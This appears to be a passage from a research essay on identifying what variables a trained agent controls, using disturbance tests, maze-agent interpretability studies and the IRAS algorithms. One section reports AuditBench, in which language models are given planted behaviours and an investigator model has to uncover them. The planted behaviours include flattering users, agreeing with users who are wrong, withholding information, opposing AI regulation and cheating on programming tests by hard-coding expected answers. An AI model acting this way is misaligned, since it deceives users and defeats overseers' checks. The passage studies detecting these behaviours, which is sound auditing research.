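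Davey tries to repair the rule instead. In his version, we may believe a hypothesis only if we have good reason to think it is the best of those easily available and would remain the best if inquiry continued. Suppose someone searches an unfamiliar forest for Bigfoot day and night, with hidden cameras, and finds nothing. The best explanation may be that Bigfoot isn't there. But if she knows little about the forest or what its animals can do, she can't be confident that this explanation will remain the best as the search continues. A researcher whose candidate has passed every test so far is in much the same position if she knows little about what the network can sense.

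### Where the test escapes the argument

Iranzo argues in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations* (2001) that comparing an explanation with its rivals isn't what justifies believing it. The test for the controlled variable fits this view quite well, because a researcher compares each candidate's movement with a prediction for that same candidate. If the list contains only bad candidates and none is a close proxy, they will all fail the test, whereas the simple form of inference to the best explanation that van Fraassen attacked would still select one of them.

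Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, give an example in which the obvious candidate fails. They trained two agents to collect a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. In agent A's training mazes, the type of floor (grass or sand) always matched the pill's side. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side. Both agents found the pill about 99% of the time when the floor matched the pill's side. When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, B still found it 99.6% of the time, but A found it only about half the time.

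The pill's position therefore fails as a candidate for A, and an analyst would discover this even if it were the only candidate on her list. She would still have to think of a replacement. In this method, analysts choose which variables to model and supply the hypotheses, and here they supplied the floor. Changing the floor determined A's choice about 99% of the time but had almost no effect on B's. Déletang and colleagues recommend probing an agent freely before deciding which variables to include. They also warn that identifying the factor responsible for such a problem can be much harder than finding the problem, though in their maze the builders had put that factor there deliberately.

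The argument still applies when a proxy passes the test. If an analyst saw only mazes in which floor and pill matched, "distance to the pill" would pass for A every time she moved them together. A pass counts only against candidates that predicted a different result.

Some tests can rule out candidates that nobody has named. Davey cites the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would very probably fail it. In her example, a detective can rule out every suspect over six feet tall without listing them. She also describes the physicist Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid. Any cause outside the liquid should have made the particles move in a coordinated way. They didn't, so Perrin could reject all such causes at once.

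Blocking a system's sensing can be a severe test in this sense. If hiding the lamp's light from the follower ends its control while the hum continues as before, then the follower was not relying only on the hum, or on heat, smell or anything else that the cover left unchanged, whether or not the researcher had thought of it. But the test can't show whether the follower controls the lamp's brightness or its apparent width, because both depend on the light.

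### Two goals in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* illustrates how a short list of candidates can shape an investigation. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. These were the two goals the researchers looked for.

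Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a fork. They tried to predict its choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line and walking distances from the fork to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The agent's choice therefore depended partly on the layout, and they concluded that it had several goals that depended on context. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the walking distance.

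They then looked inside the network for signs of the cheese goal. At one layer, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and picked out 11 that were active at the cheese's location. Replacing these channels' activations with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the other maze had the cheese in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent toward the matching part of the maze.

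This is good evidence that the network used the cheese's location, but the two goals did not account for all of the agent's behavior, because in some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner. Moving the real cheese also redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of finding cheese that the search missed.

For a disturbance test, "distance to the cheese" and "distance to the corner" would be natural candidates, each with conditions attached, but both could be wrong. An agent that heads up and to the right until walls block it would often reach the corner and would sometimes stop short of both targets. Someone who had recorded only "cheese" or "corner" as outcomes could not notice that neither candidate was right.

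Later work on an agent with several targets suggests that the search for cheese channels would not always work on other agents. This agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in order and then reach a gem. A researcher who expected each target to have its own channels would have found little, because the same channels responded to all four targets at different levels. Sparse autoencoders did not separate the targets either. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer could change which target the agent went to first. In an open maze, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time without this change, and to the green key first 94% of the time with the right constant.

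Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they moved toward zero as it collected each item. When the researchers set these activations to zero in part of the maze, the agent stayed away from that part. This suggests that the controlled variable could be the amount of the maze still marked for a visit, with a reference value of zero, rather than the distance to any one object. A researcher could test this by putting a collected key back and checking whether the activations become strongly negative again and the agent goes back for the key.

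### Evidence from AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how a source of ideas affects an investigation. The team planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, in each of the 56 language models on which Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter. In each run, as in the adapter test, another language model acted as the investigator, questioning one of these models and making ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

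A planted behavior such as "flatters the user" is an action rather than a controlled variable, because it has no quantity to disturb and no reference value. The experiment is still relevant to an earlier step, whether an investigator thinks of the right hypothesis at all, and its advantage is that the researchers know which hypothesis is right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. In this tool, a helper model writes varied opening passages, and the model under investigation continues them as plain text. When the investigator had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

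Most of the gain came from models that learned their behavior from documents describing it, on which the success rate exceeded 80%. Such a model may simply reproduce parts of those documents. A robot that learned to control a distance by trial and error would have no documents to reproduce, so the improvement may not carry over to controlled variables.

Another tool gave the investigator 50 ready-made transcripts of conversations with the model. An automated auditor called Petri had produced them from 106 standard instructions, and the team kept the most worrying or bizarre ones. Overall success fell to 30.9%, but the effect varied widely between behaviors:

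| | Chat only | Chat and transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All behaviors | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

Investigators that read the transcript summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. In half of these runs, they asked questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Investigators without transcripts almost never raised that idea. Many of the standard instructions concerned high-stakes sabotage, so the transcripts drew attention to the wrong kind of behavior for most of these models. Similarly, a researcher who starts from a ready-made list of controlled variables could use her tests on that list and miss better candidates that she would have found by exploring.

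Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. The tool listed the features that were active while a model answered 50 general questions, leaving out those that looked like noise. It helped a great deal with one model, which opposed AI regulation. The investigator found this behavior in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and in only 1 of 16 without it. The listed features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and they led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to show that a tool can make a difference, so it is not typical. Three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

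The autoencoder also produced a useful clue for a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. One feature described the input and output formats of programming contests. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for that kind of cheating.

The investigator made a similar mistake with a model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The transcript summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but the investigator interpreted it as a wish to please the user. A disturbance, such as a user asking for a flat, serious tone, might have distinguished the two explanations, but the investigator would have needed to think of both before it had a reason to try this.

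## Screening a long list and revising it

A longer list is less likely to leave out the controlled variable. In a simulator it need not take much longer to test, because the researcher can use the same disturbed run to test every candidate that can be computed from the log.

### Testing many candidates on one run

Marken's *The Test for the Controlled Variable* presents a computer demonstration with three candidates. Three characters move around a screen while donuts come toward them. The player picks one character and uses the mouse to make it dodge the donuts, but the mouse moves all three at once, so an onlooker can't tell which one the player picked. The program applies a separate, changing disturbance to each character and keeps computing the correlation between each character's movement and its own disturbance. The character with the lowest correlation is the one the player controls.

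To see why this works, write $m$ for the effect of the mouse and $d_i$ for the disturbance to character $i$, so that its position is $p_i = m + d_i$. If the player wants the first character to follow a path $r$, the mouse has to supply $m = r - d_1$, which gives

$$p_1 = r, \qquad p_2 = r - d_1 + d_2, \qquad p_3 = r - d_1 + d_3$$

Suppose $r$ and the disturbances are unrelated and equally variable. The first character's correlation with its disturbance is then zero, and the other two have correlations of about 0.58. The first character still moves a lot, but only because the player keeps changing its reference value.

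The program has to choose one of its three candidates. If the player looks away and waves the mouse at random, all three correlations will be about 0.71, and one will be the lowest by chance. Requiring a correlation below a threshold, such as 0.3, would let the program return "none of these".

MindReadings' *Control of Size*, a version of the rectangle task, instead scores area and perimeter on the same run with a stability factor,

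$$S = 1 - \frac{V_\text{obs}}{V_\text{exp}}$$

where $V_\text{obs}$ is the candidate's observed variance and $V_\text{exp}$ is the variance it would have without control. Powers's standard of one tenth corresponds to $S = 0.99$. The score doesn't require a reference value, which helps when there are thousands of candidates. MindReadings' *Nature of Control* suggests holding a cursor an inch to the right of its target. The average error is then large, but the stability is high.

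A wrong candidate can also score well. If the rectangle's height varies evenly between 80 and 125, someone who controls area perfectly will score 1 for area and about 0.98 for perimeter.

For a network in a simulator, the researcher can get $V_\text{exp}$ for the whole list from two runs. She records the network's actions in an undisturbed run, then replays them in the same episode with disturbances added. Nothing opposes the disturbances in the second run, so every logged quantity moves by its full predicted amount. A third run, with the same disturbances and the network acting normally, gives $V_\text{obs}$.

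### Why correlation with actions is a poor filter

With 10,000 candidates, it is tempting to start by discarding those that are unrelated to the agent's actions. Powers's cursor experiments showed that this could discard the right one, and Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, explains why. He simulated a controller whose action keeps building up for as long as there is an error:

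$$\frac{da}{dt} = k(r - p), \qquad p = a + d$$

He held $r$ at zero and varied $d$ slowly at random for 1,000 simulated seconds. The correlation between action and disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance affects the action only through the perception. The action and the perception directly affect each other, but their correlation was 0.002.

The reason is that, when $r$ is zero, the perception is proportional to the action's rate of change. Over any period in which the action starts and ends at the same value,

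$$\int a\,\frac{da}{dt}\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a_\text{end}^2 - a_\text{start}^2\big) = 0$$

so the correlation is zero, and collecting more data would not change this.

Marken repeated Powers's experiment, using the same invisible disturbance on two trials. People's hand movements were nearly identical both times, but the cursor's movements were not, even though the cursor was their only source of information about the disturbance.

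In the follower's recording, the beacon's position correlates above 0.99 with the follower's position. Separation correlates with the follower's position at only about −0.05, if the small wobbles in separation are unrelated to the beacon's position. A filter based on the follower's position would therefore keep the beacon's position and drop separation. A filter based on the follower's individual steps would do better, because the follower steps right when the separation is 4 and left when it is 2. Similarly, in the simplest loop, where $a = O(r - p)$ and $r$ is fixed, action and perception are perfectly correlated. But a researcher studying an unfamiliar network may not know which measure of its actions to use.

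Gaps in the log make the problem worse. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the researcher could measure only part of the disturbance, and the unmeasured part accounted for a tenth of its variance. Adding the action to the measured part gave an estimate of the perception, but this estimate had a correlation of only 0.13 with the actual perception, because the perception varied much less than the unmeasured part of the disturbance.

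Measures from information theory can detect relationships that correlation misses, but they can fail to distinguish right responses from wrong ones. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) constructs two controllers that respond to a random bit, one that always makes the right correction and one that always makes the opposite correction. They score identically on the paper's information measures, even though without noise the first always succeeds and the second always fails.

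Programs that infer causes from data can make the same mistake as the correlation filter. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, give the example of a gene A that affects gene C both directly and through gene B, which compensates. Changing A then leaves C unchanged, so a program may conclude that A has no effect on C. They recommend intervening first and using correlations only afterwards. For instance, changing A while holding B fixed would reveal the direct effect. Their method assumes no feedback loops, so it can't be applied unchanged to a control system. Replaying recorded actions follows the same idea, though, because it prevents the agent from compensating and lets the disturbance have its full effect.

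### Passes by chance

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 candidates that the network does not control and one that it does. If her test wrongly passes 1% of uncontrolled candidates, about 100 of them will pass. If the controlled variable passes too, only about one in 101 passing candidates is controlled.

The simplest correction is to make each test stricter. With 10,000 candidates, allowing each an error rate of $0.01/10{,}000$, or one in a million, limits the chance of even one false pass to 1%. But a variable that the network controls only weakly may then fail.

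A less strict correction limits the share of false passes. For each candidate, she computes the probability that an uncontrolled quantity would do at least as well, then ranks the candidates from lowest probability to highest. She finds the last candidate whose probability is at most $0.05k/10{,}000$, where $k$ is its rank, and accepts it and every candidate ranked above it. If that candidate is at rank 40, the cutoff is 0.0002. Under fairly mild assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted candidates will be false on average.

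She can also retest the candidates that passed, using new disturbances. If 100 of them passed by mistake, about one should pass a second test with a 1% error rate, and a third test would probably remove it. A retest also gives a fairer score, because the best of 10,000 candidates probably got some of its first score by luck.

These calculations are accurate only if the stated error rate is. Kennaway generated pairs of unrelated random signals, each a million time steps long. Because the signals changed slowly, neighboring steps were almost the same, and the correlations between signals had a standard deviation of 0.023, instead of the 0.001 expected from independent steps. If a candidate passes when the actions oppose its disturbance, and the researcher sets a 1% error rate as if the steps were independent, the required correlation is only about −0.0023, and some 4,600 of the 10,000 uncontrolled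 candidates would pass. To avoid this, she can estimate the correlations that arise by chance by comparing the actions in each run with disturbances from other runs.

Powers's standard gives more protection against chance passes, because unrelated actions would rarely cancel nine tenths of a disturbance throughout a long recording. The risk is greater for conditional candidates that apply only for a few moments.

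None of this removes proxies, which will pass however often the researcher repeats the same test. She should therefore group the surviving candidates by what they predict and look for disturbances that separate the groups. If each disturbance eliminated half of the remaining groups, seven would be enough to reduce 128 groups to one. Real disturbances won't divide the groups so evenly, and some groups may be impossible to separate.

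### Revising a candidate that partly passes

Suppose the follower controls the light that reaches it, but the researcher has proposed separation as the controlled variable. Separation passes easily while the beacon's brightness is constant. She then runs a new test in which the beacon still moves but its brightness is 1, 4 or 9 times normal, each for a third of the time.

The follower still responds when the beacon moves, but the separation now averages 6 and has a variance of 6.25 (6 from the changes in brightness and 0.25 from the usual wobble). The separation typically deviates by 2.5 cells, compared with 10 for a follower that stands still. The follower removes three quarters of the expected effect, so separation is clearly related to the controlled variable, but separation fails Powers's standard.

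The next step is to compare the remaining variation with everything else in the log. It is unrelated to the beacon's position but closely related to brightness:

| Brightness of the beacon | Average separation | Brightness divided by separation squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/9 |
| 9 | 9 | 1/9 |

The last column suggests a better function, $L/(b - x)^2$, where $L$ is the beacon's brightness. The light reaching the follower varies in this way, so the follower could plausibly sense this quantity.

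The researcher derived this formula from these recordings, so their agreement with it is weak evidence. She needs a new disturbance for which the revised candidate and its rivals predict different results. For example, the follower might adjust its separation to the beacon's brightness and ignore other light. To test this, she could return the beacon to normal brightness and fit the follower with a small lamp that supplies three quarters of the light the follower usually receives. A follower that controls total light should move out to six cells, where the beacon supplies the remaining quarter, while one that responds only to the beacon's brightness should stay at three. If it moves to six, she should still cover its light sensor to check that control fails.

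Marken describes a similar revision in *Just Following Instructions*, using disks on a screen. A person seems to be controlling the size of a target disk while the surrounding disks stay the same. Varying the surrounding disks shows that the person is controlling the relationship between the target and those disks.

A candidate can also fail partly for reasons that don't call for a new function. Kennaway points out that the disturbance must have a size and speed the system can handle. A beacon that moves two cells per step would outrun a follower that moves one. The reference value may also have changed, as it does for the modified follower. These possibilities are worth checking first, because adding terms to a formula can make almost any candidate fit, as the distance model did in Marken's tracking experiment once he gave it four extra parameters.

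### Opposition that no candidate explains

Suppose the player in Marken's demonstration ignores the individual characters and keeps the point midway between the first two still. The mouse then has to supply

$$m = -\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2)$$

The characters' correlations with their own disturbances are about 0.71, 0.71 and 0.82. The original program would pick the first or second character, but a threshold of 0.3 would correctly reject all three.

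The mouse movements also help identify the missing candidate. Their correlation is about −0.71 with each of the first two disturbances and zero with the third. The player is therefore opposing the first two disturbances, even though none of the listed candidates is stable.

In this case the researcher can calculate the missing candidate. If the player keeps a weighted sum $w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + w_3p_3$ at zero, then

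$$m = -\frac{w_1d_1 + w_2d_2 + w_3d_3}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}$$

Fitting the mouse movements to the three disturbances therefore gives the weights, up to a common factor. Here the weights are ½, ½ and 0, which identifies the midpoint. One run can select a candidate from an infinite family of weighted sums if control is good and the controlled variable belongs to that family. Area, for example, is not a weighted sum. MindReadings plots the rectangle's width against its height, which gives a straight line for someone controlling perimeter but a curve for someone controlling area.

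The same approach works without a formula. A researcher can disturb everything the simulator lets her change, one thing at a time, and look for responses. With the humming beacon, turning up the hum would make the follower move away. No quantity in her log would explain this, because she hadn't changed the light, and the separation had been steady until the follower moved. She would then know that the list was missing something affected by the hum.

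A system's response to a disturbance does not show exactly what the system senses, as with the heater near the thermostat. In Kennaway's version of that example, the heater is a candle, and someone who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a device that detects candles. The researcher should therefore list what else her disturbance changed and treat each of those quantities as a candidate.

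### Checking a source against known answers

To measure how good a source of candidates is, a researcher needs systems whose controlled variables she already knows. Several demonstrations of the test use such systems. Marken (1992), in *Disturbances*, describes five numbers that wander around a screen, only one of which is a control system. When the user jerks the mouse, all five shift, but the control system returns to its path. When the user moves the mouse slowly and aimlessly, the user can't see which one it is. In MindReadings' *Detection of Intention*, three cars appear to follow a red one, but only one actually does. Slow, smooth changes to the red car's path work best for finding it, so the right disturbance can differ even between two simple demonstrations.

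Researchers can tell human participants which variable to control. In *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013) asked 16 students to control the shape, the motion or the sequence in the same animated display.

These examples start with a short list of candidates. A more relevant test would require the method to find the function as well, and one family of algorithms has been tested this way. *Identifying regulation with adversarial surrogates* (2023) reports tests of an algorithm, IRAS, on four synthetic data sets and one natural one. IRAS searches for a function of the recorded variables that is much steadier in the real recording than in a shuffled copy. This is like comparing the follower's real separation with the separation between paths from unrelated recordings.

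Looking only for the largest contrast between real and shuffled data can produce artifacts. Teichner, Brenner and Meir (2025), in *Identifying dynamic regulation with machine learning using adversarial surrogates*, give the example of heart rate, which can change only so much in a second. Shuffled data contain impossible jumps, so a function that just detects such jumps would seem well regulated. The algorithm therefore alternates between two parts. One proposes a function, and the other adjusts the shuffled data until they look the same as the real data under that function. The first part then has to find a better function, and the cycle repeats until it can't find one.

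IRAS assumes a fixed reference value. In *Identifying Dynamic Regulation with Adversarial Surrogates*, Teichner, Brenner and Meir (2023) extended it to reference values that change over time and compared both versions on simulated systems. They scored each answer on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the known controlled variable and 2 means no correlation. In one simulation, a cell kept the total amount of two proteins near a level that rose and fell. The extended version scored 0.012 and IRAS scored 1.82.

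In another, bacteria divided on reaching a certain size, the reference value, which drifted over the generations. The new version scored 0.046 and IRAS 0.66. IRAS had mixed the reference value into the controlled variable. It found roughly the size at division minus twice the size at birth, which stays near zero even as the reference value drifts, because a newborn cell is about half the size at which its parent divided.

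These results show that an algorithm can recover a controlled variable from recordings without a list of candidates. But the systems had only a few recorded variables, and IRAS can also pick out conserved quantities such as energy, so its answers still need a disturbance test. Teichner, Meir and Margaliot (2024), in *Analysis of the Identifying Regulation with Adversarial Surrogates Algorithm*, prove that IRAS converges, but their proof covers only weighted sums with Gaussian noise and a starting point close enough to the answer. The newer version can't find fixed reference values, so a researcher would need to run both versions. When a simulated system had two independent controlled variables, each run of the newer version found one of them, so it is worth running several times.

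The corresponding check for sources of candidates in trained networks is still a proposal. To get a network whose controlled variable is known, a researcher could write a controller by hand, train a network to copy its actions in a wide range of disturbed situations, and confirm that the network resists the same disturbances. This is safer than training a network with a chosen reward, because that network might learn to control a proxy. The researcher could then collect 100 candidates from each source for each of many networks trained to copy a controller, and count how often the list includes the controlled variable or an equivalent formula. AuditBench does something similar for planted behaviors.

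Each source's candidates should also pass more often than random ones. In the follower's recording, $b - wx$ meets Powers's standard for any $w$ between about 0.91 and 1.08. A weight chosen at random between −2 and 2 falls in that range about 4% of the time, so a source that proposed such formulas with a 4% pass rate would be no better than guessing. Researchers have compared sparse-autoencoder features with random ones in studies of robots and language models, but using a random baseline to find controlled variables is also a proposal.

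A third proposal is to check whether independent sources agree. If two sources each picked 100 of the same 10,000 candidates at random, they would share one on average, so sharing 20 would be strong evidence that both had found something real. The shared candidates might still be proxies, especially if both sources used the same undisturbed recordings. Agreement between a source based on activations and one based on disturbed behavior would be more convincing.

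The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many variables both sources missed. Suppose disturbance tests confirm eight controlled variables from one source and six from another, with four in common. The first source includes four of the second's six, or two thirds. If it includes two thirds of all the controlled variables, its eight imply a total of 12. The two sources together include ten, so about two are missing. This assumes that the sources miss variables independently. If both tend to miss variables that the network holds very steady, the true number missing will be higher.
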